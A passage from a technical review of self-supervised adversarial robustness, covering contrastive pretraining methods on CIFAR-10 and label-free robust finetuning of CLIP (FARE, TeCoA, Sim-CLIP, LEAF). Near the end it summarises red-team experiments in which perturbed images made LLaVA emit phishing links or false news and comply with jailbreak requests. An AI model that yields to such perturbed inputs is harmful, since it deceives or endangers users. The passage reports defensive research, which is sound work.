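4. Update the weights to lower the contrastive loss:

$$\ell_{con} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k^-)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. After training, researchers discard the projector and keep the encoder.

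Suppose one view of a horse photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to the other view of that photograph, 0.3 to a view of a dog and 0.1 to a view of a ship. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.82 and 1.22. The fraction is 6.05 / 9.09, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41.

The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of the batch, so the loss is a cross-entropy in which every image is its own class. The negatives also discourage collapse, because if every embedding were identical, the fraction in this example would be one third and the loss would rise to 1.10.

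### Three ways to add a classifier

There are three common ways to turn an encoder into a classifier. All of them add a final layer.

| Protocol | Weights that change | Labelled images | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear finetuning | final layer | clean | passing images through the encoder |
| Adversarial linear finetuning | final layer | attacked | a PGD search through the whole network for every batch |
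| Adversarial full finetuning | all | attacked | the same search, plus updates to the whole network |

All three need labels, and most CIFAR-10 experiments use all 50,000. Most also use ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. Only about 5,000 of those are in the final layer, so a few hundred labelled images may be enough to fit that layer.

Standard linear finetuning takes the least compute and is the strictest test of the pretraining, because the labelled stage includes no attacks and any robustness must come from the encoder. Adversarial full finetuning is supervised adversarial training from a better starting point, so its results mix what the network learned with and without labels. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu et al., 2021) leaves out a fourth option, training all the weights on clean images, because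 it does not preserve robustness.

### RoCL: attacking an image's identity

Ordinary contrastive learning gives almost no robustness. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, fitted a linear classifier to a SimCLR encoder. The classifier correctly labelled 91.25% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.63% when the images were attacked with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

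Their remedy, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), rests on the fact that PGD needs a loss to raise but does not need that loss to contain a class. The attack starts from one augmented view, $t(x)$, and searches the ball around it for the image that the encoder is least able to match with the other view, $t'(x)$:

$$t(x)^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x' - t(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{con}\big(x',\, t'(x),\, \text{negatives}\big)$$

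Kim and colleagues call this an instance-wise attack. In the example above, it might lower the horse's similarity to its other view from 0.9 to 0.3 and raise its similarity to the dog from 0.3 to 0.8. The fraction falls to 0.23 and the loss rises to 1.48. The network now confuses the horse photograph with the dog photograph. The attack used no information about which animal each photograph shows, so it could equally have moved the image towards another horse.

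Training then adds the attacked view, $t(x)^{adv}$, to the positives, so the update pulls $t(x)$ towards both $t'(x)$ and $t(x)^{adv}$. An extra term compares $t(x)^{adv}$ with $t'(x)$ directly.

Making a network confuse one image with another has a lot in common with making it confuse classes. Kim and colleagues built instance-wise adversarial examples on a RoCL encoder and tested them on a separate network trained with supervised adversarial training. That network's accuracy fell from 81.63% on clean images to 47.25% on these examples, compared with 44.50% when PGD attacked it directly using the labels.

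With standard linear finetuning, the RoCL encoder reached 40.27% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 39.74% under 100-step PGD. Adversarial linear finetuning raised the 20-step accuracy to 47.69%, close to the 48.01% that TRADES reached with full labels. Accuracy with standard linear finetuning later fell below 30% under AutoAttack, so 20-step PGD had missed many adversarial examples.

Kim and colleagues report that RoCL mostly resists L1 and L2 attacks better than supervised networks do, but this second claim looks weaker still. L1 attacks limit the total size of the change, and L2 attacks limit its straight-line length. When they doubled the L2 radius from 0.25 to 0.5, RoCL's accuracy fell only from 66.39% to 63.82%, while the supervised network's fell from 72.26% to 59.26%. Fan and colleagues say that an attack that stops improving as the radius grows is one symptom of gradient masking. RoCL's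 L2 results may therefore be partly due to the attack getting stuck before it found changes that would fool the network.

### ACL: a clean pair and an attacked pair

RoCL perturbs one of the two views. In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) perturbed both, choosing the two perturbations jointly to make the views as hard to match as possible. They finetuned all the layers of each pretrained network adversarially, using all the labels, and then tested it with PGD. Attacking both views in pretraining gave 50.12% accuracy under PGD, barely above the 49.97% from ordinary SimCLR pretraining. Clean accuracy was 78.68%, below the 79.90% of a network with no pretraining. They concluded that training only on the worst case damages the features.

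Their final method, adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), therefore adds a second contrastive loss on the two clean views:

$$\ell_{ACL} = \ell_{con}(\text{clean pair}) + \ell_{con}(\text{attacked pair})$$

This raised accuracy under PGD to 52.82% and clean accuracy to 82.19%.

Using both pairs caused a problem in the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its average and spread, because these differ between clean and attacked images. ACL therefore keeps separate normalisation parameters for each kind of image and shares all the other weights. Accuracy under PGD after full finetuning was 52.82% with separate parameters and 40.10% with a single shared set.

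The choice of set also decides whether the finished encoder is robust. With standard linear finetuning and the clean set, ACL reached 91.02% accuracy on clean images and 0.20% under PGD. With the attacked set, it reached 79.76% on clean images and 30.31% under PGD. ACL therefore trains an ordinary encoder and a robust one that share most of their weights, and users who want robustness need to select the attacked set.

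### Image identity and class are different tasks

Contrastive pretraining teaches the encoder to tell images apart, but the test measures how well it sorts them into classes. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, the size Jiang and colleagues used, about 50 of the other images share a given image's class. The loss treats them all as negatives and pushes their representations away from that image's.

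Training without labels affects robustness in two ways. First, some of the training goes into resisting changes that make one horse look like another, which would do no harm in the test. Second, the test attack searches for changes that cross the boundary between two classes, which the pretraining attack did not specifically look for, so an encoder can resist the pretraining attack and still fail the test. Fan and colleagues call this problem cross-task robustness transferability and designed their method, AdvCL, to reduce it.

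They also identified a mismatch in the images. SimCLR's augmentations often keep only a small part of a picture, so RoCL and ACL attack fragments, whereas the attacker in the test changes the whole picture. AdvCL leaves the two augmented views clean and attacks the original image as an additional view:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{con}\big(t_1(x),\, t_2(x),\, x+\delta,\, x_h\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta',\, c)$$

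Training minimises the average of this over all images. The contrastive loss now treats all four views of an image as positives for one another. The view $x_h$ contains only the image's fine detail, mostly edges and texture, which a Fourier filter separates from the smooth areas. Fan and colleagues included it because attacks tend to alter fine detail.

The second term introduces something like classes. Before training, a separate encoder computes an embedding of every image, and the k-means algorithm sorts these embeddings into K groups. Each image's group number, $c$, is its pseudo-label. The network is then trained adversarially with cross-entropy $L$ on these labels, so it is trained to resist changes of category as well as changes of identity.

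### Which parts of AdvCL matter

Fan and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-10 with standard linear finetuning. They measured every robust accuracy in this comparison with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Views in the contrastive loss | PGD-20 | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| One augmented view attacked, the other clean | 42.12% | 77.07% |
| Both augmented views attacked | 42.48% | 73.12% |
| Both attacked, plus both clean | 43.51% | 74.22% |
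| Original image attacked, plus both augmented views clean | 50.19% | 80.17% |
| The same, plus the fine-detail view | 50.45% | 80.85% |

Attacking the original image instead of one augmented view adds 8 points, which is most of the gain. The fine-detail view adds a quarter of a point.

The result did not hold in RoCL, where Kim and colleagues measured 36.6% accuracy under PGD when they used the original image for the attack and 40.27% when they used an augmented view. RoCL and AdvCL differ in several other ways. For example, AdvCL's loss includes two clean augmented views alongside the attacked original, and AdvCL also trains on pseudo-labels.

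The pseudo-labels contribute less than the choice of view. Adding them raised AdvCL's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.89% to 50.45%, and its clean accuracy from 77.73% to 80.85%. The best pseudo-labels came from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, so this version of AdvCL benefits from a large outside image dataset. It also averages the cross-entropy over five clusterings, which have from 2 to 500 clusters. Pseudo-labels from a SimCLR encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 did nearly as well, at 50.10% with ten clusters.

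However, Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, found a much larger difference. When they reran AdvCL with clusters from CIFAR-10 alone, clean accuracy was 73.23%, about seven points below the 80.34% that Fan and colleagues had reported for ten such clusters. Accuracy under AutoAttack was about five points lower than with the ImageNet version. The value of the outside data is therefore still uncertain.

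### DynACL: from strong augmentation to weak

Luo and colleagues traced the weakness of contrastive methods to their strong augmentations, which harm robustness. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentations because, if two views of a horse are nearly identical, the encoder can match them by their pixels and learns little about horses.

The training images are distorted fragments that no longer resemble the complete pictures in the test set. By a statistical measure of the distance between image collections, the gap was about six times as large as with the mild cropping and flipping used in supervised adversarial training. Robustness learned on the fragments therefore carries over less well to complete pictures.

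Strong augmentations can also make images from different classes almost identical. A classifier can be correct everywhere within 8/255 of two images from different classes only if the images differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. Otherwise, the regions around them overlap. Earlier work had found that CIFAR-10 meets this condition under mild augmentation. Under strong augmentation, the smallest difference between images of different classes falls nearly to zero, because a crop may be entirely black or entirely white whatever the picture showed.

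A fixed medium strength is a compromise between these needs. With standard linear finetuning, ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.62% at full augmentation strength to 41.79% at half strength. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, changes the strength during training instead:

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch (one pass through the training images), $T$ is the total number of epochs and $K$ is now the number of epochs between changes. With $T$ = 1,000 and $K$ = 50, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. At $s$ = 1, a crop may keep as little as a tenth of the picture, and the colours often change. By the end of training, little more than the random flip remains. The ACL loss starts with equal weights on the clean and attacked pairs, which move during training towards one third and five thirds respectively.

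So the encoder learns general features from heavily distorted images early on, then becomes stable on images like those in the test. DynACL reached 45.04% under AutoAttack. It also borrows two training techniques from other contrastive methods, but Luo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the changing schedule.

After pretraining, a variant called DynACL++ addresses the mismatch between identity and class. It clusters the images using the encoder's own clean branch, trains a final layer on the cluster labels, and then trains the whole network adversarially on them for about 25 epochs. It uses no true labels or outside images, and it raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.46%. AdvCL is slower because it trains on cluster labels throughout pretraining. On one graphics card, AdvCL took 105 hours, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 30.3 for DynACL++.

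### Learning without negative pairs

Contrastive losses work best with large batches, which provide many negatives. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, avoided negatives by starting from BYOL, which *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced. BYOL trains an online network to predict the output that a second network, the target, gives for another view of the same image. In Gowal and colleagues' version, BYORL, PGD first changes the online network's view so as to make the two outputs disagree. With θ for the online weights, ξ for the target weights, and $v$ and $v'$ for the two views, the loss is

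$$\max_{\delta}\Big[\,2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(q_\theta(v+\delta),\; z_\xi(v')\big)\Big]$$

where $q_\theta$ is the online network's prediction and $z_\xi$ is the target's output on a clean view.

A constant output would bring this loss to zero, and there are no negatives to penalise it. What prevents collapse in practice is the slow change of the target. The gradient changes only the online network, and after each step the target's weights move a small part of the way towards the online weights:

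$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

The value of $m$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so the target moves at most 0.4% of the way towards the online network at each step. An update can move the online output towards the target's, but it cannot directly move the target's output. UAT-OT holds its clean output fixed during an update for the same reason. Collapse is still possible, and the risk increased when Gowal and colleagues also trained the online network to give matching outputs for clean and attacked images.

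### Robustness from 500 labels

BYORL trains its encoder without labels, and its main advantage is that it needs very few labels afterwards. Gowal and colleagues compared it with UAT-FT, whose pseudo-labels contain many mistakes when few true labels are available. They tested with a sequence of strong attacks that included MultiTargeted and parts of AutoAttack.

At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as UAT-FT when labels were scarce, and a few points less accurate when they were plentiful. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels (500 images), BYORL matched or beat UAT-FT using 10% to 20% of the labels.

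Gowal and colleagues give more exact figures for an L2 radius of 128/255. With 500 labels and no images from outside CIFAR-10, BYORL reached 65.43%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled web images raised this to 75.50%, above the 72.91% of the best earlier method, which used every label. However, Carmon and colleagues had selected those web images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's labels, so the second result depended on more than 500 human labels.

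The final layer also needed no adversarial training. With all labels and the web images, standard linear finetuning gave 77.09% and adversarial linear finetuning gave 77.61%. On an ordinary BYOL encoder, neither protocol got above 0.05%.

Contrastive pretraining can improve pseudo-labels too. Jiang and colleagues pretrained a network with ACL, finetuned it on the labelled images to produce pseudo-labels, and then trained adversarially on all the images, starting from the pretrained weights. With 1% of the labels, accuracy under PGD was 50.67%, compared with 30.46% for UAT++ without pretraining. The pretrained network's pseudo-labels were 86.73% correct, compared with 37.67% for UAT++. Luo and colleagues later repeated the procedure with 1% of the labels and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 45.65% with ACL and 46.95% with DynACL++.

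### What is left after full finetuning

Adversarial full finetuning gives higher robust accuracy than the linear protocols, but much of that accuracy comes from the labels. Every method in the table below uses all the CIFAR-10 labels during finetuning, and the supervised baseline also uses them in pretraining. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, from two sets of experiments with ResNet-18.

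| Pretraining | Fan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.19% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 47.88% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 49.27% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL, ImageNet clusters | 49.77% | 49.97% |
| AdvCL, CIFAR-10 clusters | – | 48.58% |
| DynACL | – | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | – | 50.31% |

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, AdvCL beats supervised pretraining by 3.6 points and ACL by 3.1. When Luo and colleagues used a more carefully tuned supervised baseline, these leads shrank to 1.0 and 0.5 points, and RoCL fell from ahead of the baseline to well behind it. So label-free pretraining probably helps a network that will later train on every label, but most of the advantage reported in 2021 came from a weak baseline.

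Differences among the contrastive methods are also small after this stage. AdvCL's half-point lead over ACL in Fan and colleagues' results is 50 of the 10,000 test images, and under 20-step PGD ACL was ahead, 52.82% to 52.77%. DynACL++ loses its lead over DynACL, presumably because true labels make the extra training on cluster numbers redundant.

Pretraining saves time in the labelled stage. An ACL network reached 47.38% accuracy under PGD after one epoch of full finetuning, while a network starting from random weights took 74 more epochs to reach the same level. Pretraining itself takes much longer than the 74 epochs it saves, so the saving matters mainly when several tasks share one encoder.

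### Work since 2025

Recent work has tried to reduce the computation needed for pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) replaces SimCLR's two views with 16 crops of each image. Its loss pulls each crop's embedding towards the average for its image and, to prevent collapse without negatives, rewards embeddings that spread out in many directions. Training on 16 crops at a time takes far fewer epochs.

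They combined this with "free" adversarial training, an older technique for supervised networks. It uses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the weight update, and repeats each batch, here three times, so that the attack can build up. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier. Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Pretraining | Epochs | Minutes | Clean | PGD-20 |
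|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 2 crops, PGD | 500 | 934 | 72.86% | 16.81% |
| SimCLR, 2 crops, free | 167 | 157 | 70.25% | 24.50% |
| 16 crops, PGD | 30 | 530 | 76.55% | 28.49% |
| 16 crops, free | 10 | 97 | 75.88% | 33.34% |

The combination took about a tenth as long as the SimCLR baseline and doubled its accuracy under attack. Each change also helped on its own. But the baseline is weak, since RoCL had already reached 40.27% in 2020 with the same number of PGD steps and the same radius. The experiment is good evidence that the combination saves a lot of time, but not that it is more robust than earlier methods.

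Other researchers start from publicly released, pre-trained encoders. An attacker can download such an encoder and build adversarial examples that transfer to many classifiers based on it, without knowing what those classifiers do. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, defend against this with three encoders. They finetune two public ones on adversarial examples and train a third on clean local images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system relies on the more confident classifiers. These tend to be the one for the clean-trained encoder when the input is clean, and the ones for the finetuned encoders when it has been attacked.

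Lei and colleagues aim to avoid the usual loss of clean accuracy. They cite an earlier defence that raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Their system, using public encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, kept average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 93.5% and raised it on SVHN from 66.4% to 94.6%. Much of the SVHN gain probably comes from adding an encoder trained on the local data.

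Their adversarial finetuning uses labels, so the defence as a whole needs labels. Their attacker targets the public encoder, not the finished system. This threat is realistic for released models but weaker than the white-box attacks in the CIFAR-10 experiments above, and the robustness figures are not comparable.

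## Can a pretrained encoder be made robust by matching its own outputs?

An encoder that already works well can supply the targets for its own adversarial finetuning. The finetuned encoder learns to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original gives the clean image, so it needs no labels. Researchers have tested this mainly on CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image-text model. On datasets it was not finetuned on, CLIP becomes about as robust this way as it does with labels, and it loses less accuracy on clean images.

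### CLIP and the systems built on it

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which map images and text to vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them with a contrastive loss on 400 million captioned images, so that an image's embedding is more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions.

This makes zero-shot classification possible, meaning classification without any training on the classes in question. For each class $k$, the user writes a sentence $t_k$, such as "A photo of a horse", and the classifier picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image:

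$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_k \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

CLIP's cosine similarities serve as class scores, so PGD and AutoAttack work on it as they do on any other classifier. Its accuracy falls to roughly zero under attack, even at a radius of 1/255.

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them, also use CLIP's image encoder. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied two of them, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which connect the same frozen CLIP encoder to different language models. An attack on one often works on the other. Photographs altered within a radius of 4/255 to disrupt OpenFlamingo's captions also lowered LLaVA's captioning score from about 115 to 25.5. (The score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people.) An attacker may therefore need only the public encoder to disrupt a system whose other parts are secret.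 A robust encoder could protect many such systems at once, if they still work when it replaces the original.

### TeCoA: finetuning with class labels

The usual baseline is TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is supervised adversarial training with CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The text encoder stays fixed, and the image encoder trains on attacked ImageNet pictures with the loss

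$$\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t_k))\big)}$$

where $y$ is the correct class and the sum includes all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems. The loss only uses sentences about ImageNet classes, so finetuning can distort an image's similarity to any other sentence. The loss also ignores the length of the embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, so finetuning could double the length of one image's embedding and halve that of another without changing the loss. But LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use embeddings without rescaling them to a standard length, and their other parts were trained on the original ones.

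### FARE: the original encoder as the target

Schlarmann and colleagues' alternative, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses neither labels nor the text encoder. With $\phi_0$ for the frozen original encoder and φ for the copy in training, the loss for an image is

$$L_{FARE}(\phi, x) = \max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \|\phi(x') - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The training algorithm works as follows:

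1. Compute the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, $\phi_0(x)$.
2. Use PGD to find the altered image whose embedding under the current encoder lies furthest from that vector.
3. Update the current encoder to reduce this distance.

The two encoders are identical at the start of finetuning, so the loss gradient at the clean image is zero, as in VAT and TRADES. PGD therefore needs to start from a random point nearby.

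This loss differs from the consistency losses that can collapse because its target is frozen. If the new encoder gave every image the same embedding, it would be far from most of the targets, because $\phi_0$ gives different images different embeddings. UAT-FT's pseudo-labels also protect against collapse. FARE's target is a whole vector instead of a class, so it also preserves distinctions that no list of classes contains, but it preserves the original encoder's mistakes too.

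The ball includes the clean image, so a low loss means the new encoder's embedding of that image is also close to the original encoder's. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining anything else.

A small distance also limits the change in zero-shot predictions. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that, for any sentence $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2$$

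and the same holds with the length of the new embedding in the denominator. The proof first rescales both image embeddings to length one. The two cosines can then differ by no more than the distance between the rescaled vectors, because the sentence's vector also has length one. Rescaling accounts for the factor 2 divided by the length. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies within a distance of 1, no cosine similarity changes by more than 0.2.

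The proof doesn't require the two embeddings to come from the same image, so the bound also applies to $\phi(x')$, the embedding of an attacked image. If the highest-scoring class leads every other class by more than twice the bound, the attack can't change the prediction.

In practice the distance remains well above zero. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Schlarmann and colleagues searched for the largest change with 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at a radius of 4/255. The table gives the average squared distance from the original embedding of the clean picture. Here and below, "-2" and "-4" mark finetuning at a radius of 2/255 and 4/255.

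| Encoder | Clean picture | Attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings are fairly stable under attack, but finetuning moved them far from the original encoder's embeddings. FARE's embeddings of even attacked pictures are closer to the original encoder's than TeCoA's embeddings of clean pictures are.

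### How robust FARE is

Schlarmann and colleagues finetuned a large CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14) with each method for two passes through ImageNet, using ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, including photographs of cars, flowers and textures. To measure robust accuracy, they ran AutoAttack's first two attacks, both forms of APGD with 100 steps, on 1,000 images per dataset.

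| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Other 13: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

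TeCoA does much better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher than TeCoA's at each training radius, while its robustness ranges from 6.5 points lower to 3.6 points higher. The fairest comparison is between FARE-4 and TeCoA-2, because their clean accuracy is similar. FARE-4 is ahead by 1.1 points on clean images, 2.3 points under attacks of radius 2/255 and 5.4 points at 4/255.

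FARE-4's half-point lead over TeCoA-4 at the larger radius is not meaningful, because it comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. FARE-4 scores 50.0% on PCAM without any attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, the two averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

FARE has a clearer advantage inside vision-language models. Schlarmann and colleagues averaged LLaVA's scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. Without an attack, the average was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE-2 and 61.6 with TeCoA-2. Under a sequence of APGD attacks at 4/255, it was 1.0 with the original encoder, 26.3 with FARE-4 and 24.0 with TeCoA-4. FARE therefore makes LLaVA much harder to disrupt, but an attacker can still remove more than half of its performance. With TeCoA's encoders, LLaVA also reported more objects that weren't in the picture than it did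 with FARE's.

These results are partly luck, or at least go beyond what the loss trains for. An image encoder of this type produces a vector for each patch of the picture and one for the whole picture. FARE's loss uses only the whole-picture vector, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use the patch vectors, which the bound on cosine similarity doesn't cover. Including all the vectors in the loss took more memory and brought no improvement.

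The fine-tuned encoders did better against attacks that aim for a specific sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 APGD steps to try to make LLaVA output one of six harmful texts, such as false financial news or a link to a phishing site. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts at both 2/255 and 4/255. At 4/255, it succeeded in 3 of 150 attempts with FARE-2, 5 with TeCoA-2, and none with FARE-4 or TeCoA-4.

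Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, images that make the model comply with harmful requests. With an image altered by up to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE-4. But it complied with 12 or 13 even with an unaltered image. They warn that a better attack might find more failures.

### Does the choice of distance matter?

FARE's loss uses the squared L2 distance, but other measures could replace it. Schlarmann and colleagues tried the L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between the two embeddings, when finetuning a smaller CLIP encoder (ViT-B/32) at 4/255. The attacks were the same two from AutoAttack.

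| Distance in the loss | ImageNet: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Other 13: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 51.1% | 29.6% | 14.8% | 48.6% | 33.7% | 21.9% |
| L1 | 51.2% | 30.1% | 15.1% | 48.6% | 33.9% | 21.9% |

The largest difference is half a point, or five of the 1,000 test images.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, argue for cosine similarity instead of L2 distance. They say that L2 distances between points become nearly equal in high-dimensional spaces, so the distance between an image and its attacked copy may be close to the distance between unrelated images. They also say that L2 distance favours similarity between pixels over similarity in meaning.

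Neither argument is convincing. For any two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|_2} - \frac{v}{\|v\|_2}\right\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

so maximising cosine similarity is the same as minimising squared L2 distance after rescaling both vectors to length one. If distances become uninformative in many dimensions, rescaling alone won't necessarily fix it. And FARE's loss compares embeddings, not pixels. The real difference is that cosine similarity ignores length, which Schlarmann and colleagues consider a drawback for vision-language models.

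Sim-CLIP also replaces the frozen original with a Siamese design, in which one set of weights processes both the clean and the attacked image. With $R_c$ and $R_p$ for the two embeddings, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(R_p, \mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(R_c, \mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that the update treats the vector as a constant. The first half moves the attacked embedding towards the clean one. The second half moves the clean embedding towards the attacked one, which is the movement that UAT-OT was designed to avoid.

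The stop-gradients in Sim-CLIP's loss, as written, do not prevent collapse, though Hossain and Imteaj say they do. Each half of the loss supplies the part of the gradient that the other leaves out, so together they give exactly half the gradient of $-\cos(R_p, R_c)$ without stop-gradients. A collapsed encoder still achieves the lowest possible loss. Sim-CLIP probably avoids collapse because it starts from a good encoder and trains for only two passes through ImageNet with a small learning rate. The loss also does nothing to keep the embeddings close to those of the original encoder.

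Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP beats FARE in most of their tests. For LLaVA's captions at 4/255, for example, Sim-CLIP-4 scored 90.3 and FARE-4 scored 83.5. Schlarmann and colleagues had measured only 40.9 for FARE-4 on the same task and radius, so the attack in the Sim-CLIP tests was probably much weaker. In zero-shot classification, where the two papers' figures for FARE-4 nearly agree, Sim-CLIP's lead is small, with an average of 24.4% over six datasets at 4/255 compared with 24.0% for FARE-4.

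Even if Sim-CLIP's lead over FARE were reliable, it would not show that cosine similarity is the better measure, because Sim-CLIP also changes the target and halves the batch size. The training attack may differ too. Hossain and Imteaj write that they discarded the class labels, but their formula for the attack raises the cross-entropy on the true label. They did not test FARE with only the distance changed, so the cleanest comparison is still the L1 experiment, where there was almost no effect.

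### Encoders that have no text encoder

TeCoA needs a text encoder to embed the class names, but FARE needs only an image encoder. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) were therefore able to use FARE to make robust versions of DINO and DINOv2, image encoders trained without labels or captions.

The encoders were tested on judging similarity. In the NIGHTS dataset, people saw a reference picture and chose which of two others resembled it more. The encoder chooses between the same two pictures by comparing their cosine similarities to the reference, and its accuracy is the share of its choices that match the human ones. The attack alters the reference picture with 100 steps of APGD at 4/255.

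| Encoder | Finetuning | Clean | APGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | none | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | none | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% |

Guessing between two options would give 50% on clean pictures, so these figures are not comparable with accuracy on ImageNet. Adversarial finetuning made the encoders agree more with people even on clean pictures, an exception to the usual loss of clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that this is because finetuning suppresses features that carry little meaning, and people judge similarity mainly by meaning. They found no sign of gradient masking when they tried more attack steps, larger radii, and an attack that uses no gradients.

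TeCoA was more robust than FARE on this task with every CLIP encoder tested. FARE was more robust when the encoders were used to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar picture in a small labelled collection. The attacker, who knew the encoder but not the collection, tried to make such images pass as safe, using 200 APGD steps at 8/255. A FARE encoder detected 92.2% of unaltered images and 75.0% of attacked ones, while a TeCoA encoder detected 79.0% and 70.4%. The original CLIP encoder detected 91.6% and 4.2%. The labels in this experiment only classify the retrieved pictures and are not used to train the encoder.

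### Making the text encoder robust

The same idea works for sentences. A robust image encoder does nothing for a system whose input is text, such as an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, therefore apply FARE's loss to the text encoder in a method called LEAF. For a sentence $s$, the loss is

$$\max_{s':\, d(s, s') \le k} \|\psi(s') - \psi_0(s)\|_2^2$$

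where $\psi_0$ is the frozen original text encoder and $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. They trained with $k$ = 1.

An attack on text cannot take small gradient steps, because characters are discrete. LEAF's attack puts a space at each of 50 random positions in turn and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The Charmer attack searches more thoroughly, but its stronger setting takes 118 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 3.2 seconds for LEAF's attack. In a short trial, text encoders trained with the two attacks were almost equally robust, at 60.2% and 59.8%.

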